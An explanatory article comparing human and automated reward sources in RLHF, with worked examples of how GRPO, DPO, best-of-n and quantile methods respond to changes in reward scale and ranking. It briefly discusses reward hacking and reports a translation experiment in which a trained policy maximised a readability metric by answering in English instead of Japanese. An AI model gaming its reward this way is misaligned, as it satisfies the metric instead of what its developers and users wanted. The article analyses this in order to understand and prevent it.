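# Human and automated rewards in RLHF: what changes when the source of the reward changes

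## How alignment procedures use a reward, and who supplies it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training a language model to give responses that people prefer. Developers collect judgements of the model's output, convert them into a numerical reward, and then train the model to make high-reward responses more likely. RLHF became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) treats it as one component of post-training, the set of steps that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. Much of the feedback now comes from other language models or from programs that check answers, so the word "human" in the name is no longer strictly accurate.

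The policy is the model being trained. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible response. The reward source is the person or automated system that judges the responses. Each judgement from that source is a label, which may be a score, a pass or fail, or a preference between two responses.

Take the prompt "A train leaves at 14:35 and arrives at 17:10. How long is the journey?" Response A says 2 hours 35 minutes and nothing else. Response B wishes the traveller a pleasant trip, shows some working, and arrives at 3 hours 25 minutes. A person who does the subtraction prefers A. A reward model, which is a neural network that developers have fitted to earlier preferences, outputs 1.8 for A and 0.6 for B. An LLM judge, meaning a language model with a prompt that tells it to grade, outputs 8 and 5 out of 10. A verifier, here a few lines of code that compare the answer with a stored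 one, outputs 1 and 0. (The numbers are invented; the formats are typical.)

An algorithm that receives only the scores could easily tell these four sources apart by their formats. But reducing each pair of scores to "A beats B" produces four identical labels, so a procedure that needs only the better response will behave the same way with all four sources. Many alignment procedures have this form and accept any reward function. Any problem must therefore come from other prompts, where the four sources disagree, or from procedures that use the size of a score as well as the order.

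### From comparisons to a policy

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), describes the standard RLHF pipeline as having three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good responses written by people. The fine-tuned model usually serves as the reference policy, the starting point from which later training should not move too far.

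The second stage collects comparisons. Raters see a prompt with two responses and pick the better one, because people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. To turn these choices into numbers, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired contests. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, starts from a hidden positive strength for each item, with the chance that A wins equal to A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Writing each strength as e raised to a score r gives the form that RLHF uses:

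P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

For the train question, the difference is 1.8 − 0.6 = 1.2, and σ(1.2) is about 0.77, so the model predicts that A wins roughly three comparisons in four. Adding 10 to both scores would not change this prediction, so comparison data can determine only the differences between rewards, and the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary.

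The reward model is normally a language model with its output layer replaced by a small head that produces one number. Training minimises −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the stored comparisons. The loss is 0.26 for a pair that the model orders correctly by a margin of 1.2, and 1.46 for a pair that it orders wrongly by the same margin. According to Lambert, developers most often make only one pass through the data, to avoid overfitting. Liu and colleagues point out that this basic fit assumes every rater has the same underlying preferences.

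In the third stage the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser shifts probability towards the high scorers. Left alone, this step can carry the policy into odd regions of text where the reward model happens to give high scores to poor writing. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for distance from the reference policy, and they measure that distance by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. In words, it is the average, over responses drawn from the policy, of the logarithm of how many times more probable the policy makes the response than the reference policy does. With π(y) for the policy's probability of response y and π₀(y) for the reference policy's,

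KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π₀(y) ), summed over all responses y.

The value is zero when the two distributions agree. If the reference policy splits evenly between A and B and the policy gives A 90%, the divergence is about 0.37. The full objective is then

maximise (average reward) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where β sets how strongly the penalty pulls back. This problem has an exact solution: π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β). Starting from an even split between A and B, with the reward model's scores above, β = 1 gives A a probability of 0.77 and β = 0.5 gives it 0.92. Doubling every reward at β = 1 would have the same effect as halving β, so the right β depends on the scale of the rewards.

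Nobody can enumerate all responses, so early large systems approximated the solution with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. Notation for the penalty weight varies between papers. Liu and colleagues write it as τ. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) also multiplies the reward by 1 − β, so its β does not mean the same thing as the β in the formula above.

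### The four sources

| Reward source | What it receives | What it returns | Rough cost and speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rater | Instructions, a prompt, two or more responses | Usually a preference, sometimes a rating | About $1 or more per label; minutes |
| Reward model | A prompt and one response | A number with no fixed range | One pass through a network; a fraction of a second |
| LLM judge | Instructions, a prompt, one or two responses | A preference, a tie or a grade | Under $0.01 per label; seconds |
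| Verifier | A response, with a stored answer or a set of tests | Pass or fail | Almost nothing to match an answer; more to run tests |

The two prices are Lambert's figures for 2026. He adds that human preference data can cost more than $10 per prompt. In 2023, Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labelling was over ten times cheaper than human labelling. By Lambert's figures, it is now at least a hundred times cheaper.

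A modest training run of 1,000 updates with 512 responses each needs 512,000 labels. At $1 apiece, human labels would cost $512,000, and raters would have to finish each batch before the next update. Human labels therefore mostly reach the policy indirectly. Developers train a reward model on a few tens of thousands of human comparisons, and the reward model then scores every response during the run.

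An LLM judge needs no training on the task, only a prompt. Lambert reproduces one from MT-Bench, a test of chat assistants, in which the judge must compare two responses, give a short explanation, ignore the responses' length and order, and finish with a code for A, B or a tie. Lee and colleagues got a finer signal by taking the probabilities the judge assigned to "1" and "2" as its next token and normalising them into a soft label such as 0.6 to 0.4. Because judges tend to favour a response for its position in the prompt, the team ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

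Verifiers suit mathematics and code, where a program can compare a final answer or run tests. Some verifiers are neural networks. An outcome reward model, for example, learns from solutions marked correct or incorrect, so it needs no pairs of responses, and it outputs a probability that a new solution is correct. With prompt-specific rubrics, a language model writes a checklist for the prompt, with items such as "includes exactly five artifacts", and a judge then grades each response against it. Lambert describes rubrics as a way to get nearly verifiable criteria for prompts that have no checkable answer.

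### Replacing the human labels

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) is RLHF with preference labels from a language model instead of humans. The term comes from Anthropic's work on Constitutional AI, in which a model picks whichever of two responses better fits a set of written principles. That first system used both human and AI preferences.

AI labels can enter the pipeline at either of two points. In the version that Lee and colleagues call canonical, a language model labels a dataset of comparisons, and developers fit a reward model to those labels. The rest of the pipeline stays the same, apart from a small change to the loss so that it accepts soft labels. In direct RLAIF, there is no reward model. The labeling model grades each response from 1 to 10 during training, and the reward is the average of the possible grades, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each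 and rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

The direct version avoids a problem that Lee and colleagues call staleness. A reward model learns from the initial policy's responses, and as training changes the policy, its new responses become less like the ones in that dataset. A general-purpose judge never trained on the initial policy's responses, so it cannot go stale in this sense, though it may still grade the new responses poorly. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, human evaluators liked the RLAIF and RLHF policies about equally for summaries and helpful dialogue, which is a large part of why replacing human feedback with AI feedback caught on.

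### Procedures that need only sampled access

Sampled access means that a procedure can obtain labels for responses it chooses but has no information about how the source produces those labels. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, formalise a version in which the learner can draw independent responses from the reference model and query the reward of any response it has drawn. They measure the learner's efficiency by the number of draws. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) allows slightly more access, since its algorithms can also look up each response's probability under the reference model.

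The simplest such procedure, best-of-n, draws n responses to the prompt, scores them all and keeps the highest scorer. The model's weights do not change, so a company can use the method on a model it can access only through an API. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) gives the example of a car manufacturer that uses customer feedback to improve a third-party in-car assistant. Returns diminish quickly as n grows. If scores never tie, the winner of n draws outscores on average a fraction n/(n + 1) of fresh responses, which is 80% for n = 4 and 94% for n = 16. These figures are the same for every reward source, and they describe only how responses rank by that source's own scores.

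A variant of best-of-n saves computation by sampling only until a score passes a cut-off. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) returns the first answer that a learned verifier scores above the cut-off. On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, about two draws per prompt beat an adaptive form of majority voting at any budget. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, draw one batch, then use its best score and the time it took to decide whether the likely improvement from a second batch justifies the wait. The slower the first batch, the lower the score at which they stop. Both rules compare a score with a cut-off, whereas best-of-n compares scores only with each other. Raw reward-model scores are not comparable across prompts or reward models, so Jacobson and colleagues convert each score to a rank before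 applying the cut-off.

Policy-gradient training does change the weights, and it is less obvious that sampled access should suffice for it. To raise the average reward one needs its gradient, the direction in which to move the model's parameters. The average is a sum over every possible response, far too many to compute. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, derive the standard way round this. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, and substituting that identity turns the sum into an average over samples:

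gradient of average reward = average over sampled responses of [ reward(y) · gradient of log π(y) ].

For each sampled response, the training algorithm computes the change to the model's parameters that would make the response more probable, then multiplies that change by the response's reward. The algorithm needs only the reward's numerical value and doesn't have to differentiate through its source, so the reward can come from a network, a program or a person.

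The raw estimate is noisy, and practical algorithms subtract a baseline so that a response counts as good only if it beats expectation. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict that expectation. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese developer DeepSeek used for its reasoning models, drops the critic. It samples a group of responses to one prompt, scores them, and gives each the advantage

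advantage = (its reward − group mean) / (group standard deviation).

If a verifier passes two of four responses, the mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the passes get +1 and the failures get −1, and the update makes the passes more probable. If all four fail, every difference from the mean is zero and the prompt provides no training signal. This is one reason Liu and colleagues regard training on verifiable rewards mainly as an exploration problem, in which the labels contain little noise but positive ones may be rare.

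### Learning from stored comparisons

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from the same objective and ends with no reward queries at all. The derivation, which Liu and colleagues give in full, reads the exact solution backwards. If the optimal policy is π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) divided by a constant Z that makes the probabilities sum to one, then the reward must be

r(y) = β · log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) + β · log Z.

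Computing Z is hopeless, since it sums over all responses. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and there Z cancels. What remains is a loss that contains nothing except the two policies and a stored pair:

loss = −log σ( β · [ log( π(chosen)/π₀(chosen) ) − log( π(rejected)/π₀(rejected) ) ] ).

Minimising the DPO loss raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, with each measured against the reference policy. The policy serves as its own reward model, so DPO is simpler to run than PPO, though it keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption. Shen and colleagues place DPO outside the policy-gradient family because it replaces the average-reward objective with one built directly on preference data.

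With GRPO or best-of-n, changing the reward source means calling a different function. Basic DPO uses the source only to label the dataset before training, so changing it means relabelling the pairs and training again. The responses in those pairs may also come from another model, so the labels may not cover the responses the current policy generates. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) draws this distinction between offline RLHF, which has only a fixed preference dataset, and online RLHF, which collects new preferences during training.

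### Target reward and proxy reward

None of these procedures refers to what the designers want. The target reward is the judgement the designers want the model to satisfy, often that of a specified group of people. If the procedure samples a reward that differs from the target, that reward is a proxy. Lambert calls the reward signal in RLHF "at best a proxy objective".

The proxy reward can be written as the true reward plus an error. Even an error that averages near zero can cause problems, because optimisation selects responses with high proxy scores, and a response can score highly either because it is good or because it has a large error in its favour. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines the resulting failure by a threshold of selection strength beyond which the true reward falls while the proxy reward keeps rising.

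Sriraman and Block doubt that a numerical true reward exists when people only compare responses, since comparisons establish an order but no quantities. They prefer to measure win rate, the share of comparisons that a policy wins against a reference. They note that the judge in those comparisons may be human labellers or a strong language model. When it is a model, a gain in "true" reward is a gain according to another automated source, which doesn't establish that people would agree.

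A verifier can measure correctness exactly and still be a proxy for the quality of a response. On the train question, it gives full marks to a correct answer that also insults the user.

Human labels are not automatically the right target either. A rater rushing through forty comparisons may skip the subtraction and choose response B because it is friendlier, in which case the few lines of code were closer to what the designers wanted. The raters may also be the wrong people. Liu and colleagues warn that pooling raters who differ in expertise, attention and values can produce a policy that fits the intended population poorly. They leave open whether the target should be an average preference, a subgroup's preference or each user's own. They suggest studying such differences with PRISM, a dataset of 1,500 participants from 75 countries that records who each rater was. Without such records,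 researchers can't check whose preferences a dataset holds.

Lay raters cannot check some answers, such as proofs or diagnoses, so their preferences mostly record which response sounds more convincing. Lee and colleagues found AI labels far cheaper than human ones, about as good for summaries and helpful dialogue, and better for harmlessness. They still hold that in medicine, law and employment, the gold standard should be human experts trained to label carefully under strict policies. These experts are a much smaller and more expensive group than human raters in general.

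## Can a procedure that only samples a reward ignore its source?

A medical software company could run best-of-n on scores from hired doctors, then switch to an LLM judge by changing one function call. This suggests a simple argument for treating reward sources as interchangeable:

1. The procedure uses the reward only through the labels it samples.
2. Human raters, reward models, LLM judges and verifiers all supply labels.
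3. Therefore the procedure applies to all of them.

Researchers often write as if a procedure that only samples a reward can ignore its source. Shen and colleagues define GRPO for scores from either a verifier or a reward model. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) keeps the usual KL-penalised objective and takes the reward from a language model that reasons before it grades. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) covers reward models, rule-based checks and LLM judges in one framework and treats all three as proxies.

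The weak point is the word "applies", which can mean four different things:

- The procedure runs.
- The procedure raises the score that its own source gives.
- The procedure raises the target reward.
- The procedure's settings keep their meaning, so that a penalty weight or a cut-off has the same effect with the new source as with the old one.

The argument establishes that the procedure runs, but it would run with almost any reward. According to Hugging Face's documentation for TRL, an open-source training library, the GRPO trainer accepts any custom function in place of a reward model, as long as the function meets a few format requirements. The documentation demonstrates this with a dummy reward that counts the different characters in a response. Under that reward, reciting the alphabet in response to the train question would score higher than the correct answer.

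Raising the source's own score requires more than being able to sample it. Best-of-n raises it automatically if the source always gives the same response the same score, because the highest of n scores can't be lower than the first one drawn. A human rater may score the same response differently on another day, so the highest score is partly due to luck, and a second rating of that response will tend to be lower. Policy-gradient training also needs small enough steps, fresh responses from the current policy, and a source whose standard stays the same throughout the run.

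GRPO doesn't quite maximise the average score. If a response to some prompt passes with probability p, the standard deviation of its pass/fail rewards is √(p(1 − p)). GRPO divides by this standard deviation, which in a large group multiplies the prompt's contribution to the update by 1/√(p(1 − p)). That factor is 2 at a pass rate of 50% and about 10 at 1%. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) interprets it as a step size that adapts to each prompt. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that the resulting objective is an increasing function of each prompt's pass rate, averaged over prompts. Raising the objective on a single prompt therefore raises its pass rate, but raising it across several prompts can lower their average pass rate. For example, in the large-group limit, gaining one percentage point on a prompt with a 1% pass rate outweighs losing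 three points on a prompt with a 50% pass rate. Changing the source of the reward also changes these weights, since a judge may give nearly uniform scores on a prompt where a verifier's results vary widely.

A judge that only compares pairs of responses doesn't score them individually, so its comparisons have to be converted into rewards. The simplest conversion in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) averages a response's preference scores against the other responses in its group. The same response can therefore get a different reward when the others in its group change. If the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, all by the same margin, the three averages are equal and give GRPO no learning signal.

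The target reward rises only if the source and the target agree about which responses are better, and the argument has no premise that they do. The argument also doesn't cover settings, and whether those carry over to a new source depends on how each procedure uses the scores.

### Human labels are not available on demand

All four sources supply labels, but at very different rates. A short GRPO run of 200 steps, with 64 prompts per step and 8 responses per prompt, needs 200 × 64 × 8 = 102,400 labels. At one minute per label, that is about 1,700 hours of work, or 43 forty-hour weeks for one rater. Fifty raters could do it in about 34 hours, so such a run is possible. But training would stop at every step until the raters had scored that step's 512 responses, so all fifty would have to be available for the whole run.

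This calculation assumes that raters can score each response separately. Comparing every pair among 8 responses takes 28 judgements per prompt, which brings the total to 358,400.

PPO and GRPO can use fewer labels by updating the policy several times on the same batch. As Shen and colleagues explain, the algorithm then weights each token by an importance ratio, which is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. The ratios become extreme as the two policies diverge, so the run soon needs fresh responses and fresh labels. Best-of-n can't reduce labelling this way. With human raters, a chat assistant using best-of-16 would need sixteen judgements before the user saw an answer.

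In theory, a learner can query people directly instead of using a reward model. Zhang, Wei and Ying (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, give an algorithm that asks only which of two batches of outcomes is better on average. They avoid reward models because these overfit their training data and misjudge unfamiliar responses. They prove that the algorithm finds the best policy with high probability, but the proof assumes an idealised human who always picks the batch with the higher average reward. The bound on the number of trials also grows with the number of possible states and the cube of the number of possible actions. For a language model, the states are all possible partial texts and the actions are the tokens in the vocabulary. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would alone contribute a factor of more than 10¹⁴.

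Developers usually solve the supply problem with a reward model, which changes the source of the reward. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes this as a transfer of human judgements into a reusable evaluator. The reward model extrapolates from raters' judgements of one collection of responses to responses that no rater has seen. A run that queries a reward model 102,400 times is optimising the reward model, even if people made every comparison used to train it. Developers may also collect human feedback on the updated policy and refit the reward model, as the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) suggests. The source then changes during the project, so even a team that never intended to switch has to ask which settings carry over.

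### What each procedure takes from the scores

Suppose the reference policy has four equally likely responses to a prompt. Human raters score them 2, 4, 5 and 6, and an automated source scores them 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. Both sets of scores rank the responses in the same order. The table shows the results of applying GRPO and the KL-regularised objective to each set, with β = 1.

| Response | Human score | Automated score | Advantage, human | Advantage, automated | Optimal probability, human | Optimal probability, automated |
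|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.1 | −1.52 | −0.88 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.2 | −0.17 | −0.56 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.3 | +0.51 | −0.24 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.9 | +1.18 | +1.69 | 0.66 | 0.40 |

Given these four candidates, best-of-4 returns the fourth under either source. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2024) proves the general result for scores without ties. It derives a formula for the probability that best-of-n returns a particular response, and the formula depends on the reward only through F, the chance that a fresh draw from the reference policy scores lower than that response. Any transformation of the reward that preserves the order of the responses does not change F, so it does not change the distribution either. In the example, four fresh draws may include repeats, and the fourth response appears among them with probability 1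 − 0.75⁴, or about 68%. Best-of-4 returns it in exactly those cases, whichever source scores them.

GRPO's advantages depend on more than the order of the scores. If a new source multiplies every score in a group by a positive number a and adds b, each score's distance from the mean and the group's standard deviation are both multiplied by a. These factors cancel, so the advantages stay the same. (Implementations usually add a small constant to the standard deviation, which makes the cancellation inexact when the scores are almost identical.) The automated scores in the table aren't a linear rescaling of the human ones. The high automated score for the fourth response pulls the group mean up to 0.375, above the third response's 0.3, so the third response's advantage goes from +0.51 to −0.24. Training on the human scores would make the third response more probable and training on the automated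 scores would make it less probable, although both sources rank it second.

In the KL-regularised optimum, each score enters through exp(r(y)/β), so the policy depends on the gaps between scores. The human scores span four points and the automated ones less than one. With the same β, the human scores move the policy much further from the reference, to a KL divergence of about 0.50 compared with 0.06.

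Lowering β to about 0.4 for the automated source would bring the fourth response back up to roughly 0.65. But the worst response would have a probability of 9%, compared with 1% under the human scores. No choice of β can make the two policies equal, because β scales all the gaps by the same factor and the relative sizes of the gaps differ between the two sources.

Adding the same constant to all the scores for one prompt does not harm any of these procedures. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, proves that doing so does not change the Bradley-Terry choice probabilities, the KL-regularised policy or the top-ranked response. This matters in practice because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary and may differ between prompts.

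A fixed cut-off has no such protection. If the rule is to accept any response that scores at least 5, responses 3 and 4 pass under the human scores, but none pass under the automated scores. Somebody has to choose a new cut-off, and a reward model's arbitrary constants can make any single value too strict for one prompt and too lenient for another.

| Procedure | Add a constant to all scores for a prompt | Multiply all scores by a positive constant | Apply some other order-preserving change |
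|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| GRPO with one source | No effect | No effect | Changes the advantages |
| KL-regularised optimum | No effect | Same effect as dividing β by the constant | Changes the probabilities |
| Fixed cut-off | Can change which responses pass | Can change which responses pass | Can change which responses pass |

Kang also shows why procedures near the top of this table can work with a less accurate reward model. The model only has to get the top of the ranking right to choose the best response, whereas reproducing the whole KL-regularised policy also requires accurate gaps between rewards. The number of comparisons that suffices for an expected loss of ε grows like log(1/ε) for the best response, compared with 1/ε in earlier guarantees for the whole policy. Reducing the loss from 0.01 to 0.0001 multiplies 1/ε by a hundred but only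 doubles log(1/ε). The proof assumes that the best response leads all others by a fixed margin and that the true reward is among the functions the model can represent. Neither assumption is safe for open-ended writing, where many responses may be almost equally good.

GRPO's tolerance of linear rescaling also fails when the reward is a sum of scores from several sources, which is common. Even a rule-based reward often adds a correctness score to a format score. GRPO normalises only the total, so the component with the largest spread dominates. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) calculates how strongly the advantage correlates with each component. For two uncorrelated components with standard deviations of 1 and 5, its formula gives correlations of about 0.20 and 0.98. Replacing one source with another that uses a wider scale would reverse the training run's priorities, even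 if nobody changed a weight.

This happened in an experiment on English-to-Japanese translation that used one automated metric for accuracy and another for readability. The readability scores varied more. With Llama as the base model, GRPO raised readability from 0.67 to 0.90 while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The policy eventually stopped writing Japanese characters, and in one example it scored 0.99 for readability by paraphrasing the English source text in English. An LLM judge, standing in for human evaluators, preferred the GRPO translations to the base model's only 35.6% of the time. Normalising each reward component separately before adding them raised that figure to 68.8%. With the other two base models, ordinary GRPO beat the base model on translation into Japanese, though by less than the corrected version. Separate normalisation gives all the components roughly equal influence.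 Designers may not want that either, but they can then set the weights deliberately.

### Soft best-of-n and quantile-based training

One way to handle scale is to give it a visible control. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) draws n responses, as best-of-n does, but then picks one at random. Response i has probability

exp(rᵢ/λ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ/λ),

where λ is a temperature. As λ approaches zero, the procedure becomes ordinary best-of-n. As λ grows, the choice becomes uniform and the output follows the reference policy. If the candidates are the four responses in the example and λ = 1, the fourth wins with probability 0.66 under the human scores and 0.40 under the automated ones.

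These are the same numbers as for the KL-regularised optimum, and in general soft best-of-n approaches that optimum, with β = λ, as n grows. The paper proves that for scores between 0 and 1, the KL divergence between the two distributions is at most sinh²(1/(2λ))/n. At λ = 1, three draws bring this bound below 0.1. If a new source gives the same scores multiplied by ten and nobody adjusts λ, the effect is the same as keeping the old scores and setting λ to 0.1. Bringing the bound below 0.1 then takes about 55,000 draws. This is a worst-case guarantee and far fewer draws may be enough, but it shows how much a temperature can depend on the units of the score. If the new source is a linear rescaling of the old one, multiplying λ by the same factor restores the old behaviour exactly.

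Quantile-based training removes the units instead. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, replace each score by

q(y) = the fraction of the reference policy's responses to the same prompt that score no higher than y.

*InfAlign* (2024) proves that a reward of this kind is the same for any two sources that rank the responses in the same order. In the example, the rewards are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 for both sources, and with β = 1 the fourth response's optimal probability is 0.35 in both cases.

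The original purpose of the method was to solve a computational problem. DPO needs pairs of responses to cancel the constant Z, so it can't make full use of a single response with a numerical score. Matrenok and colleagues observe that Z is also the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's responses, so it depends only on the distribution of the scores. Estimating that average from samples is hopeless when high scores are rare, because a few of them dominate it. With normally distributed scores and β = 0.1, they calculate that a usable estimate would take about 10⁴⁰ samples. Quantiles avoid the problem, since for any source with continuous scores they are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average then has an exact value:

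Z = β · (exp(1/β) − 1).

Training becomes a regression in which the algorithm adjusts the policy to bring β · log(π(y)/π₀(y)) close to q(y) − β · log Z for each stored response. With β = 0.1, the target probability is ten times the reference probability for a response at the top of the distribution, about equal to it at the 77th percentile, and about one-fifteenth of it at the median. These figures hold for every continuous reward source, which is why the team says β values are comparable across domains whatever the original scale. The resulting policy resembles best-of-n with n = 1/β + 1, so β = 0.1 corresponds roughly to best-of-11.

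Amini and colleagues train a policy to imitate best-of-n, and their method also uses the reward only through F. In a test on film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the reward source, it produced half of the best trade-offs between performance and distance from the reference policy.

Estimating quantiles requires extra labels, because someone has to score a sample of reference responses for each prompt. Matrenok and colleagues used between 1 and 20 reference responses per prompt. One was enough on a dataset whose responses came from a stronger model. With a single reference response, q can only be 0 or 1, so the reward only shows whether a response did at least as well as that one. More reference responses helped when the training data came from the reference policy.

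In the main experiments a reward model supplied all the training labels and an LLM judge made the final comparisons, so no human rated the outputs at either stage. The team trained 225 models per method. When training started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and used the UltraFeedback dataset, the quantile method won 49.8% of comparisons after correction for length, compared with 39.4% for DPO and 47.0% for SimPO, a variant of DPO. When it started from a Mistral model and used the same dataset, all three methods won 38.8%. On programming problems, where the reward was the share of tests passed, the quantile method scored 32.7% and DPO 30.2%. The quantile method is competitive, but its advantage depends on the model.

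In one side result, DPO and SimPO produced policies with a strong length bias, while the methods that used numerical scores, including the quantile method, did not. The preference pairs for DPO and SimPO came from the same reward model as the scores, and its developers had specifically trained it not to favour long answers. Matrenok and colleagues suspect that converting scores to preferences discards this correction for length. If they are right, what a policy learns from a single reward source can depend on the format of the labels.

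Quantile rewards also work differently for pass/fail sources than for graded ones. Suppose the reference policy solves a problem with probability p. A failed response scores at least as high as only the other failures, so its quantile is 1 − p, while a correct response scores at least as high as every response, so its quantile is 1. Being correct therefore adds p to the reward, which is 0.05 on a problem the reference policy solves 5% of the time and 0.95 on one it solves 95% of the time. With raw scores the gap would be 1 in both cases. Matrenok and colleagues calculate Z separately for sources with few possible values, which keeps the algebra correct, but the incentive on hard problems is still weak because that follows from the definition of q. A team that switched from a reward model to a verifier and kept the quantile step would be training mainly on problems the model could already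 solve.

### When the sources rank responses differently

Converting every score to a rank solves the problem of different units, but it doesn't correct a source that orders the responses wrongly. Suppose another automated source gives the four responses 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.3. It agrees with the human raters on five of the six pairs and reverses the top two. Given these four candidates, best-of-4 now returns the third response, which the raters scored 5, instead of the fourth, which they scored 6. Quantile-based training also ranks the third response above the fourth. Rescaling the scores can't fix this because it keeps them in the same order.

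Sriraman and Block measure this kind of disagreement by drawing two responses from the reference policy and asking whether the proxy and the true reward pick the same winner. A reversal counts as an error of 1, and a tie under only one of them counts as half. The first automated source in the example has a pairwise error of zero against the human scores, even though the mean squared difference between the two sets of scores is about 16.5. The source that swaps the top two responses has a pairwise error of 0.125. (Independent draws can pick the same response twice, which is why the figure isn't one in six.)

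They prove that if the pairwise error is small and n is well chosen, best-of-n comes as close to the best achievable win rate as any procedure with the same access can. This is the most favourable result for the interchangeability argument because it requires agreement about order but not about units. It still depends on the choice of n. With the source that swaps the top two responses, the winner's average human score rises from 4.25 with one draw to 5.18 with four, then falls towards 5 as n increases, because the third response wins increasingly often. The n that suited the human raters is too large for this source.

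An overall agreement rate doesn't show where the disagreements are. If the automated source had reversed the bottom two responses instead, its pairwise error would still be 0.125, but with many draws best-of-n would almost always return the raters' favourite. Comparing sources for use with best-of-n therefore requires checking agreement specifically among the high-scoring responses.

Adjusting the temperature can't correct a reward that ranks outputs in the wrong order either. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) studies the soft best-of-n rule in a simple regression problem, where the correct output is a number and the judge's reward falls with the squared distance between the output and the judge's estimate of that number. More samples and a lower temperature bring the output closer to the judge's estimate. If that estimate is wrong, tuning the sampling doesn't remove the error.

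Even a perfect ranking can lead a learner to choose the wrong action. Zhang and colleagues describe a choice between a safe action that always earns 1 and a risky one that usually earns slightly less but occasionally earns a lot. If the risky action earns 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise earns 0.9, it averages 1.81 but loses nine out of ten comparisons with the safe action. A learner that sees only the winner of each comparison will therefore choose the safe action. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by having the rater compare whole batches, because the action with the higher average usually wins when the batches are large enough.

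Sriraman and Block acknowledge the same limit, that a small pairwise error guarantees nothing about the average true reward. The win rate may still be a reasonable target for a chat assistant, but it is a poor one where rare outcomes matter most. For example, a medical assistant wins 90% of its comparisons with another model if it gives slightly better answers nine times out of ten and a dangerous answer the tenth time.

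## Random and systematic error in human and automated labels

When an automated judge and a human rater rank two responses in opposite orders, the cause may be random error. The rater may have misread a line, or the judge may have given a grade it wouldn't usually give. Asking both again may resolve this kind of disagreement. If both would consistently repeat their answers, the disagreement is systematic, and collecting more labels from the same two sources won't resolve it. The two kinds of disagreement also affect training differently.

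A label's error has a random part, which changes when the same source labels the same response again, and a systematic part, which stays the same. A rater who skips the subtraction in the train question only when tired makes a random error, while one who never checks it makes a systematic error and picks the wrong answer every time.

Some disagreement between labelers comes from differences in taste rather than error. One person wants a short answer and another wants to see the working, and each would make the same choice tomorrow. If the target is a population's average preference and each comparison goes to a random member of that population, these differences behave like random error and average out over many labels. If one person labels the whole dataset instead, her taste affects every label and becomes a systematic error. If the target is each user's own preference, the differences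 are what the designers want to learn.

### How closely raters agree

Raw agreement can look better than it is. Two raters who each pass 80% of responses would agree on 68% of them by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa allows for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the two raters actually agree on 84% of responses, κ is 0.16/0.32 = 0.5. A κ of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. Fleiss's kappa is a version for three or more raters.

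Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. A judge that grades every response one point lower than people do correlates perfectly with them but never gives the same grade. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge that scores about 0.3 too low on a scale from 0 to 1, with a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of only 0.45. A constant shift like this can change which responses pass a fixed cut-off, but not which response best-of-n selects. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) instead uses the intraclass correlation, a statistic better suited to agreement between grades, and finds that people and language models agree best on a scale from 0 to 5.

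Han and colleagues had three trained annotators compare each of 1,994 answers with a reference answer and score it 0, 0.5 or 1. The average kappa between pairs of annotators was 0.80. Of 54 LLM judges, 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score, but only 27 of those also agreed with individual annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. The highest kappa for a judge was 0.81, slightly above the annotators' average.

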